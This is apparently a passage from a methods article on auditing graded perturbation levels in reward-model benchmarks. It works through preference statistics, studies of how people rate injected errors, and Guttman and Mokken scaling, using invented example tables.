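| Comparison | Raters who preferred the less altered response | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 or 1 | 60 | 50–69% |
| Level 1 or 2 | 70 | 60–78% |
| Level 2 or 3 | 62 | 52–71% |
| Level 3 or 4 | 52 | 42–62% |

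The intervals show which true rates of preference are reasonably compatible with the counts. They come from Wilson's formula, where p is the observed share, n the number of choices and z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

An auditor would usually begin with the overall trend. The less altered response won 244 of the 400 choices. If nobody could tell the levels apart, the expected number would be 200 with a standard deviation of 10. The result is 4.4 standard deviations above that, which is clear evidence that responses tend to get worse as they are altered more.

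If raters score single responses instead of comparing two, there are standard tests for a trend. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test is for levels that contain unrelated responses. It takes every pair of scores from different levels and counts how often the less altered response scored higher. Page's test is for scores that belong together, such as those of the five versions in one series. The auditor ranks the versions in each series from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst, adds up the ranks that each level received, and calculates

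L = 1 × R₀ + 2 × R₁ + 3 × R₂ + 4 × R₃ + 5 × R₄

where R₀ is the sum of the ranks at level 0, and so on. A series in the expected order adds 55 to L. A series in random order adds 45 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.

A significant trend doesn't show that every step is right. If raters ranked 20 series and always reversed levels 3 and 4 but put everything else in the right order, each series would add 54 to L, for a total of 1,080. Random rankings would give an average of 900 with a standard deviation of about 22, so the trend would be eight standard deviations above chance even though the last step was always reversed. The auditor therefore also has to test each step separately.

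The invented audit supports the steps from level 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. The step from 0 to 1 is borderline. Its interval starts just above 50%, but an exact binomial test gives p = 0.057, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The audit doesn't support the step from 3 to 4, but it doesn't establish a reversal or a tie either. The count is consistent with a true preference of 60% for level 3 or nearly 60% for level 4.

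More choices would narrow the interval, but small preferences take a lot of data to detect. The number of choices needed to distinguish a true preference p from 50% is about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the preference, known as 80% power. The formula gives about 190 choices for a preference of 60%, 780 for 55% and 4,900 for 52%. To claim that every step is right, the auditor needs all four tests to succeed. With 80% power each, this happens only 41% of the time (0.8⁴) even when all the steps are real. Raising that to 80% requires about 1,270 choices per step if the preferences are 55%.

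These numbers assume that the choices are independent. If five raters judge each of 20 pairs, the 100 choices contain less information than 100 choices about different pairs. The auditor can allow for this by resampling whole series when calculating the interval.

A 60% preference for the less altered response also doesn't show that 60% of the labels are right. Every label could be right, but the differences could be so small that raters often miss them. Or raters could see every difference clearly, and 40% of the labels could be reversed. The auditor can separate these cases by having several people judge the same pair. If each rater independently had a 60% chance of preferring the less altered response, five raters would be unanimous on only about 9% of pairs. If the differences were clear and 40% of the labels were reversed, they would be unanimous on nearly all pairs.

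A series of levels can still be useful if one step is weak. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds for adjacent steps multiply. In the invented audit, these odds are 60:40, 70:30, 62:38 and 52:48, and multiplying them gives a prediction that 86% of raters would prefer level 0 to level 4. If a direct comparison confirmed this, a benchmark could keep the pairs of levels 0 and 4 and drop the pairs of levels 3 and 4.

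### How people rate injected errors

Several studies have asked people to judge deliberate damage to text, but none ran the full procedure on a graded series. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) tested programs that score generated text, such as translations and summaries. They wrote 34 templates for altering sentences, covering 18 criteria such as fluency and correctness. Fifteen computer science graduates gave each template a penalty from 0 (no difference) to 10 (a drastic change). Sai and colleagues then split the annotators at random into two groups and found a rank correlation of 0.79 between the groups' average penalties, so people largely agree on which kinds of damage are worse.

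But the annotators scored the templates, not individual sentences, and they could see what each template did. One template drops words and turns "I was being followed" into "I followed", which changes who is following whom. If it dropped "very" from another sentence, hardly anyone would mind, but that sentence would get the same penalty. The scores are useful for deciding which templates to include in a benchmark, but not for estimating how many of the resulting labels are right.

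Sai and colleagues also looked at existing human ratings of ordinary outputs in several tasks, to see whether outputs that do well on one criterion do well on others. Most of the correlations, measured with Kendall's τ, were below 0.5, and many were below 0.3. Kendall's τ is the share of output pairs that two criteria put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.3 means that 65% of pairs are in the same order under both criteria. A rater's verdict on fluency is therefore a poor guide to correctness, and the auditor has to ask raters about the specific quality that the benchmark is supposed to rank.

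The choice of question can even hide damage that people noticed. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), people and an audio model rated recordings with injected defects such as noise and missing sound. For one kind of defect, the model lowered its ratings for prosody and fidelity but not for clarity, and people did the reverse. An auditor who asked only about clarity could have concluded from the model's ratings that the defect did no harm. Few of the differences between people and the model were statistically clear, so this is more an illustration than a firm result.

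There is good evidence that more errors usually mean lower quality. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) found that expert ratings of descriptions for blind and partially sighted audiences fell almost in a straight line as the number of errors rose (R² = 0.96 for Italian and 0.92 for German). Misidentified characters and wrong actions lowered ratings the most, and leaving out on-screen text lowered them the least, though the effect of leaving out text varied because some of it matters to the plot.

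Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, kept the number of errors fixed and compared four kinds. They wrote Chinese descriptions of pictures of people and changed a single character to introduce an error in age, gender, clothing colour or clothing type. Twenty-five students rated the descriptions from 0 to 100, next to either the picture or a correct description. They knew that an AI system had supposedly written the descriptions, but not that all of them contained errors. The estimated average ratings were:

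| Error | With the picture | With a correct description |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 26 |
| Clothing colour | 33 | 38 |
| Age | 53 | 51 |
| Clothing type | 53 | 59 |

All four errors change a single character, yet raters placed gender errors about 28 points below clothing type errors even when they could see the picture. Nobody rated a correct description, so the table can't show how much raters penalized clothing type errors. If correct descriptions would have scored 90, the rating of 53 for clothing type errors would be a heavy penalty. An audit that uses ratings should therefore include unaltered responses.

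The order of severity also differs between studies. In a 2020 experiment that Sun and colleagues adapted, van Miltenburg and colleagues found that colour errors were the worst, followed by gender, clothing type and age. They had recruited their raters online and showed them a correct description along with the picture. Sun and colleagues suggest that these differences in setting explain why the order changed. If they are right, an order of severity from one group of raters may not hold for another, which is a good reason to build a series from nested errors.

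Language models also departed from the human order. When shown the picture, GPT-4o rated colour errors about as highly as age errors, while people rated colour errors 20 points lower than age errors. Replacing the picture with a correct description raised GPT-4o's ratings of age errors by 32 points but changed the human ratings by only 2. Using GPT-4o in place of the students would have given different levels.

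### Faults injected into medical work

Medicine is a useful test case because experts can judge whether an error would matter. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) injected 13 kinds of error into answers to medical questions, such as wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. Two models first had to agree that an error type suited the answer, and a third model then inserted the error. A program checked that the third model had changed only what it declared, and another model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment. If an answer failed, the researchers allowed one more attempt before discarding it.

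Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, then examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or management. Most benchmarks lack this kind of evidence. It shows that a careful automatic check still let through many errors that reviewers thought would not change either.

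The two reviewers agreed on 81 of the 117 pairs. These figures imply that both saw a change in diagnosis or management in 76 pairs, neither did in 5, and they disagreed on 36. They therefore agreed on 69% of pairs, compared with the 68% expected if each had said yes at random 80.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.03. Kappa tends to be low when one answer is much more common, and the reviewers did agree strongly on some types, such as wrong doses. But the overall figure gives little reason to trust a single reviewer's verdict on a single pair.

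Most of the disagreement came from four types of error: invented evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and unnecessary urgency. Without them, agreement rises to 84%, which implies that the reviewers agreed on only about 13 of the 36 pairs with these errors. Farrow and colleagues explain that the question didn't fit these types well. An invented study may make the answer worse without changing the treatment. Blind comparisons with a broader question would have shown whether reviewers prefer the original in such cases.

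Farrow and colleagues did not verify that the original answers were free of errors. In a sample checked against search results, their checker flagged unsupported claims in 55% of the originals, though some of these flags may be wrong. Errors in the original don't reverse the label by themselves, since the altered answer normally contains them too, but the label can be reversed if the injection replaces a false statement with a true one.

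Neda Ghafouri took more care with the originals. She started with 193 runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter program, which checked the patient's identity, the dose and the required laboratory tests, among other things. She made 416 faulty runs from these, each with one error. As controls, she made 60 runs with harmless edits, such as reordered fields. The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs that skipped a required laboratory check, so an unchanged automatic score is poor evidence that an error is harmless.

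She also sorted the faulty runs into four levels of potential harm. The rules are based on the patient's condition as well as the kind of error, so leaving out magnesium counts as most severe only if the patient's magnesium is dangerously low. Clinicians have not reviewed the levels, and the models' verdicts can't replace such a review. The models detected the most harmful errors more often than the others, but most of the harmful ones were wrong doses, which the models detected easily anyway. To validate the levels, clinicians would have to compare runs from adjacent levels without seeing the rules.

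### When the raters are biased too

Developers chose constructed labels partly to avoid depending on raters' taste, so they may object that an audit by raters reintroduces that dependence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that simple predictors using only the surface form of responses could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. The predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of compared answers. People may therefore have voted partly on length or formatting, although good answers may also tend to look different from bad ones.

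In *Position*, a paper on the data behind RLHF, Bijean Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't reflect a stable preference. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content as less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100, so averaging over more raters like these would not remove the error.

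Random inconsistency among raters is a smaller problem for an audit. If 80% of raters would prefer the less altered response after careful reading, but a quarter of them guess instead, the observed preference is 72.5%. Guessing pulls every result towards 50%, so it can hide a real difference between levels but can't create a false one.

A consistent rater bias can make one level look better than the next when it isn't, but only if the feature raters favor changes with the level. A preference for long or well-formatted answers has no effect when the script changes one name in an otherwise identical response. But if the script deletes sentences, each level is shorter than the one before, and raters who prefer long answers will confirm the order regardless of what the sentences said. To check for this, the auditor can train a predictor that uses only surface features, like those of Chen and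 colleagues, on other human votes and run it on the audit's own pairs. If it picks the less altered response about half the time, the biases it has learned are unlikely to explain the raters' preference. The auditor can also include pairs that differ only by a harmless edit, where raters should show no consistent preference.

Constructed labels also rest on someone's judgment. The person who writes the rule decides that a change makes a response worse, and the script applies this opinion to thousands of responses the person never reads. Having several people read a sample of them is at least an improvement.

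Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. It then turned out to be more regular than that sense, and today nobody would reject a reading because the room feels warmer. Agreement with imperfect raters can support a rule in the same way. If enough people, programs and experts agree with a rule, it may eventually deserve more trust than a single rater who disagrees. A panel of language models adds less support than its size suggests if the models share biases.

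Bijean Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. This helps more with comparisons between level 0 and level 4 than with comparisons between adjacent levels, where the differences are small.

The objection is most convincing for false statements that sound plausible. If raters can't tell that a date is wrong, their lack of preference doesn't make the wrong date as good as the right one. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, judges rated correct and incorrect answers with and without the benchmark's correct answer, and an auditor can do the same with levels. Some raters see only the two responses, and others also get the relevant facts. Neither group is told which response the script altered. If only the informed raters prefer the less altered response, the label is probably right and the error is hard to notice. If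 the informed raters have no preference either, and there were enough of them to detect a modest one, the benchmark shouldn't score reward models on that step.

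## Guttman scaling of perturbation levels

An auditor can also check whether all of one judge's verdicts on a series are consistent with each other. If damage accumulates from level to level, a judge who notices it at level 2 should also notice it at levels 3 and 4. In 1944, the psychometrician Louis Guttman published a method for finding such patterns, which he applied to surveys of American soldiers during the Second World War. The method appealed partly because it was quick and because, as he wrote in a passage reprinted in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998), the routines "require no knowledge of statistics".

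### Cumulative scales

*MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (2015) illustrates Guttman scaling with an arithmetic test whose items run from counting to division. Suppose the test has four items: counting, addition, multiplication and division. Four items allow 16 patterns of passes and failures, but if everyone who passes an item also passes all the easier ones, only five occur. The items then form a perfect Guttman scale, and a person's total score shows exactly which items they passed, so someone who scores 2 passed counting and addition.

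Stouffer, Guttman and colleagues (1950) give a real example in *Measurement and Prediction*. They asked riflemen which physical reactions they had experienced under fire. Nine reactions came close to forming a scale, from a pounding heart, the most common, to urinating in their pants, the least common. A man who reported vomiting usually reported all six of the more common reactions too. A tenth reaction, cold sweat, didn't fit because some men with few other symptoms reported it and some with many did not. Stouffer and colleagues concluded that it depended partly on something other than fear.

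Guttman scaling only works if the questions are cumulative. "Are you over 5 feet 6 inches tall?" and "Are you over 6 feet tall?" are cumulative, because anyone who answers yes to the second must also answer yes to the first. Adding "Are you between 5 feet 6 inches and 6 feet tall?" would make the set non-cumulative, because someone over 6 feet tall would answer no to it.

For a graded series, the cumulative question is whether an altered version is worse than the original. In the table of judges by levels, a 1 means yes. Level 4 is the easiest item because its damage should be easiest to notice. A Guttman error occurs when a judge notices the damage at one level but misses it at a higher one.

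This applies only to nested errors. If each level has fresh errors, 1011 could be a reasonable row, because a judge might know the fact that level 1 gets wrong but neither of the two that level 2 gets wrong.

### A table of ten judges

Suppose ten judges give these answers about one series:

| Judges | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total | Pattern predicted from total | Deviations per judge |
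|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1111 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0111 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0011 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0001 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0011 | 2 |

The shares of judges who noticed damage, known as the marginals, are 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. They rise from level to level, as they should.

The coefficient of reproducibility is the share of cells that we can predict correctly from the judges' totals. Eight judges fit their predicted pattern exactly, and the other two deviate from it in two cells each:

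coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − 4/40 = 0.90

This just reaches the usual cutoff of 0.90. But we could predict many cells without any scale, by guessing the majority answer at each level. That means guessing 0 at level 1, which is right for 80% of the judges, and 1 at the other levels, which is right for 60%, 80% and 90%. The average is the minimum marginal reproducibility:

minimum marginal reproducibility = (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.775

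The coefficient of scalability measures how much of the remaining room for improvement the totals achieve:

coefficient of scalability = (0.90 − 0.775) / (1 − 0.775) = 0.125 / 0.225 = 0.56

This is below the usual cutoff of 0.60, so the series passes one test and fails the other. Guessing the majority answer gets nine cells wrong, while predicting from the totals gets four wrong.

El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2009), in *The Use of Electronic Data Capture Tools in Clinical Trials*, built a scale of how advanced a trial's data software was. They reasoned that a system with advanced features would have the basic ones too. The scale's reproducibility was 0.901, almost the same as in the invented table, but its scalability was higher, at 0.79. If they used the formula above, guessing the majority answer would have been right only about 53% of the time, which left much more room for the scale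 to improve on guessing than in the invented table.

### Where the cutoffs come from

Both cutoffs are conventions. Stouffer and colleagues write that they "arbitrarily set" the standard of 90% reproducibility, and they compare this judgment to choosing a 5% level in significance testing. The cutoff for scalability comes from the 1953 paper in which Menzel introduced the coefficient. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, quotes Menzel's tentative suggestion that the level of acceptance "may be somewhere between .60 and .65", so a series with a scalability of 0.56 isn't clearly different from one with 0.61.

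Stouffer and colleagues also didn't consider 90% reproducibility sufficient. They wanted errors to be scattered at random, because many people with the same deviant pattern would suggest a second variable. For items with two possible answers, they recommended testing at least ten, with several marginals between 30% and 70%, and warned that four or five items with marginals outside that range would give little assurance. The invented series has four levels, and only level 2 has a marginal in that range. Most graded series would have this problem, since few scripts produce ten distinct levels.

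The advice about marginals matters because extreme marginals inflate reproducibility. Suppose the damage is so crude that 95% of judges notice it at every level, and the few misses are random. No level is easier to notice than any other, so there is no order to find. Yet the expected reproducibility is about 0.93, which is above the cutoff. This can easily happen in an audit, because judges who see the original next to a damaged copy may notice nearly all the damage.

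### Rival ways of counting errors

The count of four deviations depends on a choice. Guttman himself drew a dividing line in each respondent's row, at the place that left the fewest answers on the wrong side. For the judge who answered 0010, the line can go before level 3, which predicts 0011 and leaves one wrong answer. It can also go after level 4, which predicts 0000 and also leaves one. The row 0101 likewise has one error, whether we compare it with 0111 or with 0001. The table then has two errors instead of four:

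| Method | Errors | Reproducibility | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the pattern predicted from the total | 4 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Compare with the nearest scale pattern | 2 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

With Guttman's method, the same answers pass both tests comfortably. An audit that reports a coefficient without the counting rule is incomplete, because the rule can determine the result.

Linacre (1992), in *Stochastic Guttman Order*, objects that Guttman's line is ambiguous, as it is for both deviant rows here. This matters to an audit because the possible readings imply different errors by the judge. If 0010 is a faulty version of 0011, the judge noticed the damage at level 3 and missed it at level 4. If it is a faulty version of 0000, the judge noticed nothing and marked level 3 by accident. Predicting from the total removes the ambiguity by giving every row with the same total the same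 predicted pattern, but it doesn't show what the judge noticed. Kenny and Rubin proposed this rule in 1977, and Linacre reports that the statistics packages SAS and SPSS-X adopted it as their default.

There are also two kinds of scalability coefficient. Menzel's compares the observed errors with the largest number possible given the marginals. Loevinger's H, the basis of Mokken scaling, counts errors in pairs of levels and compares them with the number expected by chance.

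### What chance alone would produce

Kenny and Rubin (1977), in *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling*, suggest two ways to calculate the reproducibility expected by chance. The simpler one assumes that a person's answer to one item is unrelated to their answers to the others. In the invented table, every judge would then have a 20% chance of marking level 1, a 60% chance of marking level 2, and so on. Going through the 16 possible rows gives an expected 5.5 deviations in 40 cells, or a reproducibility of 0.86. Ten such judges would reach 0.90 or more about 45% of the time, so 0.90 is very weak evidence that the judges' answers form a scale.

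Kenny and Rubin's other method also accounts for some people giving more positive answers than others. This is more realistic for judges, some of whom mark almost any change as worse.

We can correct for chance in the same way as for the marginals: (0.90 − 0.862) / (1 − 0.862) = 0.28. Green proposed an index of this type in 1956 and suggested a minimum of 0.50, so the invented table is well below the threshold. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children* applies the same minimum to the order in which infants master social tasks.

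Guttman's method has no complete theory of sampling. Stouffer and colleagues gave a rough standard error for reproducibility, at most 0.013 for 100 people and five items, but noted that it is invalid if the errors aren't random. They also wrote that a complete theory would need to define how items are sampled and what it means for no scale to exist.

In the invented table, the deviations can't be independent, because a judge who marks an unexpected level must leave an expected one unmarked. If we treat the ten judges, not the 40 cells, as the sample, the standard error is about 0.06. Leaving out the judge who answered 0010 raises reproducibility to 0.94 and scalability to 0.71, so whether the series passes depends on one judge's answers.

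### Right orders that fail the test

A more basic problem is that reproducibility can fall below the cutoff even when the levels are in the right order for every judge. The judges imagined in the calculation of chance reproducibility are each more likely to notice the damage as the level rises from 1 to 4, but their expected reproducibility is only 0.86.

Guttman's model is deterministic. It assumes that a judge either can or can't notice a given amount of damage, regardless of luck or lapses of attention, so all differences between rows come from differences between judges. If the judges are equally attentive, their rows differ only by chance, and chance produces Guttman errors even when the levels are in the right order.

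Linacre (2000) simulated data from the Rasch model, in which the probability of passing an item depends on the gap between the person's ability and the item's difficulty. The coefficient of reproducibility depended on how widely abilities and difficulties were spread, and hardly on the number of people or items. Reaching 0.9 required people of widely differing ability. An auditor could therefore raise the coefficient by replacing a panel of equally careful experts with a mixture of experts and inattentive readers, without changing the responses.

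Pooling several series could have the same effect. If the damage is obvious in some responses and hidden in others, rows from the first group will be mostly 1s and rows from the second mostly 0s. These rows fit a scale well, but mainly because the responses differ.

Linacre concludes that, from the perspective of Rasch measurement, these coefficients "have little to offer in evaluating data quality". His view is partisan, since he published it in a journal devoted to Rasch measurement, but his simulations support it. *Guttman Scale*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that researchers now almost never use the method to construct attitude scales. Some still use it as a preliminary check. *Assessing early childhood developmental functioning in the parental screening tool*, for instance, applies the 0.9 cutoff to items about child development before fitting a Rasch model.

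### Reading the rows

For an audit, the rows are more useful than the coefficients, because they show which steps have support. A judge who marks both of two levels, or neither, provides no evidence about their order. Only judges who mark one and not the other do:

| Step | Marked only the higher level | Marked only the lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Level 2 to 3 | 3 | 1 |
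| Level 3 to 4 | 2 | 1 |

The order of levels 3 and 4 depends on the only three judges who distinguished them, and one of the three disagrees with the other two. Reproducibility is still 0.90 because most of the correctly predicted cells come from the other judges.

Reichenheim, Moraes and Bastos (2026), in *Guttman error graphs*, found the same kind of problem in a simulated five-item scale with a strong overall coefficient. Some pairs of items had no Guttman errors, but the worst pair had 66.9% as many as would be expected if the answers were unrelated. They recommend plotting the errors for every pair, which would be easy for a series with four levels.

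An auditor who finds a weak step between two levels may be tempted to merge them. The study of infants similarly combined tasks of about equal difficulty, passing a child who succeeded at either one. If we merge levels 3 and 4 in the invented table and count a 1 on either as a 1, every row fits, and reproducibility and scalability both rise to 1.00.

Merging levels 3 and 4 reduces the number of errors, but this is weak evidence for the scale. All ten judges have a 1 in the merged column, so that column can't contain an error. Stouffer and colleagues warn against reducing errors this way, and the problem doesn't show up in the coefficient of scalability here. Merging may still be right if people can't tell the levels apart, but then the benchmark should also stop scoring reward models on pairs that compare level 3 with level 4.

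### What a perfect scale does not prove

Some ways of calculating the coefficients don't test the constructed order. Guttman's procedure rearranges rows and columns until a pattern appears, and standard software sorts the columns by their totals. If someone accidentally swapped the labels of levels 1 and 4 in the invented table, reproducibility would be 0.55 with the columns in their labelled order. Sorting the columns would undo the swap and bring reproducibility back to 0.90. The auditor therefore has to keep the columns in the order that the rule claims.

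We can't infer from a perfect scale what the judges responded to, even when the columns are in the right order. Suppose an original answer has 100 words, and each of four levels adds 50 words of accurate background. Four judges differ only in the word limit above which they mark a version as worse. With limits of 120, 170, 220 and 270 words, they answer 1111, 0111, 0011 and 0001. Their answers form a perfect scale, but the versions are all equally accurate, and a user who wants the background may find each one better than the last.

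Stouffer and colleagues write that scale analysis "gives no judgment on content" and that an item can fit a scale because it correlates with the intended quality, without being part of it. Someone therefore has to read the levels to decide what they have in common. A control series that grows in length at the same rate, but has no injected errors, also helps. If that series scales equally well, the judges may be responding to length.

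A perfect scale also doesn't show how large the steps are. Winsteps' *No non-extreme persons/items*, a help page for Rasch software, explains that perfect Guttman data contain information only about order. Probabilistic models estimate how far apart two items are partly from how often people pass the harder item but fail the easier one, which never happens in perfect data.

The table can look more consistent than the judges are, because every judge has to assess all four levels, and someone who spots a false date at level 4 will look for it at level 3. Having each judge assess every level also conflicts with the advice to show each rater only one pair from a series. Language models avoid the problem if each comparison runs in a separate session. With human judges, the auditor should at least vary the order of the levels and check whether those who saw level 4 first noticed more at level 1.

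A judge who says that two versions are worse than the original hasn't said which of the two is better. The two judges who answered 1111 said that all four versions were worse, and they could rank those four in any order without changing the table. We can infer an order of quality from the table if all judges see the same loss of quality at each level and differ only in how much loss they tolerate, because a larger loss then exceeds more judges' tolerance and gets more ones. A perfect scale doesn't confirm that assumption, because judges who disagree about the losses can also produce one.

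For example, suppose level 1 of a medical answer doubles the dose of a drug, and level 2 keeps the wrong dose and adds that doctors first prescribed the drug in 1066. Everyone marks level 2 as worse than the original, but only a pharmacist marks level 1 as worse. These judgments fit a perfect scale with level 2 at the more damaged end. But the pharmacist might well rather have a patient read level 2 than level 1, because the absurd date would warn the patient not to trust the dose.

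## Mokken scaling and the test for one order shared by all judges

In 1971, Robert Mokken published a version of Guttman's scale that allows for lapses of attention by giving each judge a probability of noticing the damage at each level. *Mokken Scale Analysis* (van Schuur, 2003) describes two models of this kind. The weaker one orders only the judges, while the stronger one also puts the levels in the same order for every judge, which a constructed label requires.

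### Two models

Both models place judges on a single scale, written θ. In an audit, θ is a judge's strictness, meaning how readily the judge marks an altered version as worse than the original. The weaker model, monotone homogeneity, makes three assumptions:

- Unidimensionality: judges differ in only one respect that affects their answers. This fails if some judges care about facts and others about style.
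- Local independence: among equally strict judges, the answer at one level doesn't help to predict the answer at another. This fails if a judge spots a false date at level 4 and then looks for it at level 3.
- Monotonicity: at each level, a stricter judge is at least as likely to mark the damage as a more lenient one.

Nobody can observe θ directly, so researchers test monotonicity with the rest score, a respondent's total over all items except the one being tested. Van Schuur gives an example with nine religious beliefs and 1,019 Dutch respondents. Of those who held none of the other eight beliefs, 7% believed in reincarnation. The share rose with the rest score to 98% among people who held seven of the others, then fell to 93% among those who held all eight. The fall is statistically significant, so a researcher might drop the item, but van Schuur adds that a significant violation can still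 be too small to matter.

If monotone homogeneity holds, we can rank judges by their totals, but the order of the levels may still differ between judges. Suppose a lenient judge has a 30% chance of marking level 2 and a 50% chance of marking level 3, while a strict judge has chances of 90% and 80%. Both chances rise with strictness, as the model requires. Yet the lenient judge is more likely to mark level 3 than level 2, and the reverse is true for the strict judge.

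The stronger model, double monotonicity, rules this out. If P₁(θ) is the probability that a judge of strictness θ marks level 1, and so on, then

P₁(θ) ≤ P₂(θ) ≤ P₃(θ) ≤ P₄(θ) for every θ

Invariant item ordering means that, in a graph with one curve per level, the curves may touch but never cross. A constructed order requires this property because the benchmark applies one label per pair to all judges. If level 3 is worse than level 2 for lenient judges but better for strict ones, a label that marks level 3 as worse is wrong for the strict judges.

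Some models determine in advance whether items have one order shared by all judges. *Do items order?* (2020) points out that the Rasch model assumes a shared order of difficulty, while the two-parameter model, in which items also differ in how sharply they separate people, excludes one. An auditor who fits a Rasch model will therefore get curves that never cross, regardless of how the judges responded.

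Even curves that really don't cross can't show which of two altered versions a judge would prefer. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2017) note in *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis* that direct comparisons between stimuli need other measurement models. Choices between level 2 and level 3 therefore need a separate analysis, for example with the Bradley–Terry model.

### Loevinger's H

Mokken scaling measures how well items form a scale with a coefficient that Jane Loevinger introduced in the 1940s. Van Schuur illustrates it with 100 people and two items. Sixty people pass the easier item and 20 pass the harder one. If the answers were unrelated, 20 × 40/100 = 8 people would pass the harder item and fail the easier one. Only two people do, so H is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. In general,

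H = 1 − (observed Guttman errors) / (errors expected if the answers were unrelated)

H is 1 if there are no errors, 0 if there are as many as expected by chance, and negative if there are more. For a single item, we add up the observed and expected errors over all pairs that include it, then apply the same formula. For the whole scale, we add them up over all pairs.

Mokken required a positive H for every pair of items and an H of at least 0.3 for every item. By convention, a scale is weak if its total H is between 0.3 and 0.4, medium between 0.4 and 0.5, and strong at 0.5 or above.

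In the table of ten judges whose reproducibility was 0.90, six judges marked level 2 and two missed level 3. The expected number of errors for this pair of levels is therefore 10 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.2.

| Levels | Observed errors | Expected errors | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
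| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.25 |
| All pairs | 2 | 4.0 | 0.50 |

The levels fail both of Mokken's requirements, even though the total H of 0.50 nominally makes this a strong scale. Level 3 is involved in both errors, compared with 2.4 expected by chance, so its item H is only 0.17. The pair of levels 3 and 4 has a negative H, so the judges contradicted the claimed order of these two levels more often than expected by chance.

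Real questionnaires can fail in the same way. Sijtsma and van der Ark analysed 541 heart patients' answers to 14 questions about low mood and social inhibition. The total H was 0.36, enough for a weak scale, but two pairs of questions had a negative H, so the set did not meet the definition. When they treated mood and inhibition as separate scales, H rose to 0.55 and 0.52. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows that negative associations can also point to faulty questions in AI benchmarks.

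### How many judges

Ten judges are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for an audit. H falls from 0.50 to 0.38 if we leave out one of the two judges who marked every level, and rises to 0.70 if we leave out the judge who answered 0101. Leaving out each judge in turn and combining the results gives a standard error of about 0.28. The usual 95% interval then runs from −0.05 to 1.05, although H can't exceed 1. *Range-Preserving Confidence Intervals and Significance Tests for Scalability Coefficients* describes a transformation that keeps the interval within the possible values, but it doesn't make up for having so few judges.

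With more respondents, the standard formulas work reasonably well. Kuijpers, van der Ark and colleagues (2016), in *Bias in Point Estimates and Standard Errors of Mokken's Scalability Coefficients*, simulated samples of 50 to 1,500 people. The average error in H was always below 0.05, and it was largest for small samples in which all items were equally popular. The bias arises because the software takes the order of the items from the sample, and chance can change that order. An auditor can avoid this by counting errors against the constructed order. The 95% intervals contained the true value nearly 95% of the time. The main exception was a set of ten equally popular yes-or-no items, for which the intervals contained it only about 90% of the time.

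How many people a study needs depends on how good the items are. Straat, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2014), in *Minimum sample size requirements for Mokken scale analysis*, simulated the procedure that sorts a pool of items into scales. The procedure needed 250 to 500 respondents to sort at least 95% of items correctly when the items were good, and 1,250 to 1,750 when they were poor. These numbers don't transfer directly to an audit, because the auditor already knows which levels belong to a series.

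Watson, Egberink and colleagues (2018), in *What are the minimal sample size requirements for Mokken scaling?*, come closer to what an auditor needs. They took 7,510 people's answers to a 14-item well-being questionnaire and drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes. In samples of 50 people, H averaged 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.07. In 173 of these samples, the interval around H extended below 0.3, so the sample couldn't establish even a weak scale. This never happened in samples of 250.

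Single items needed much more data. The weakest item had an H of about 0.33, and even with 1,000 people, its interval extended below 0.3 in 715 of the 1,000 samples. Watson and colleagues recommend more than 250 to more than 1,000 respondents, depending on the aim. An audit usually depends on its weakest step, so an auditor should plan for the upper end of that range.

### Why a high H is not enough

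H can be positive even when the claimed order of the items is wrong, because it measures how strongly answers go together. Suppose someone had swapped the labels in van Schuur's example and claimed that the item passed by 60 people was the harder one. The 42 people who passed only that item would now count as errors, against 48 expected, and H would still be 0.13. Standard software sorts the items, which would hide the mistake, so the auditor has to check first that the shares of judges who marked each level rise in the constructed order.

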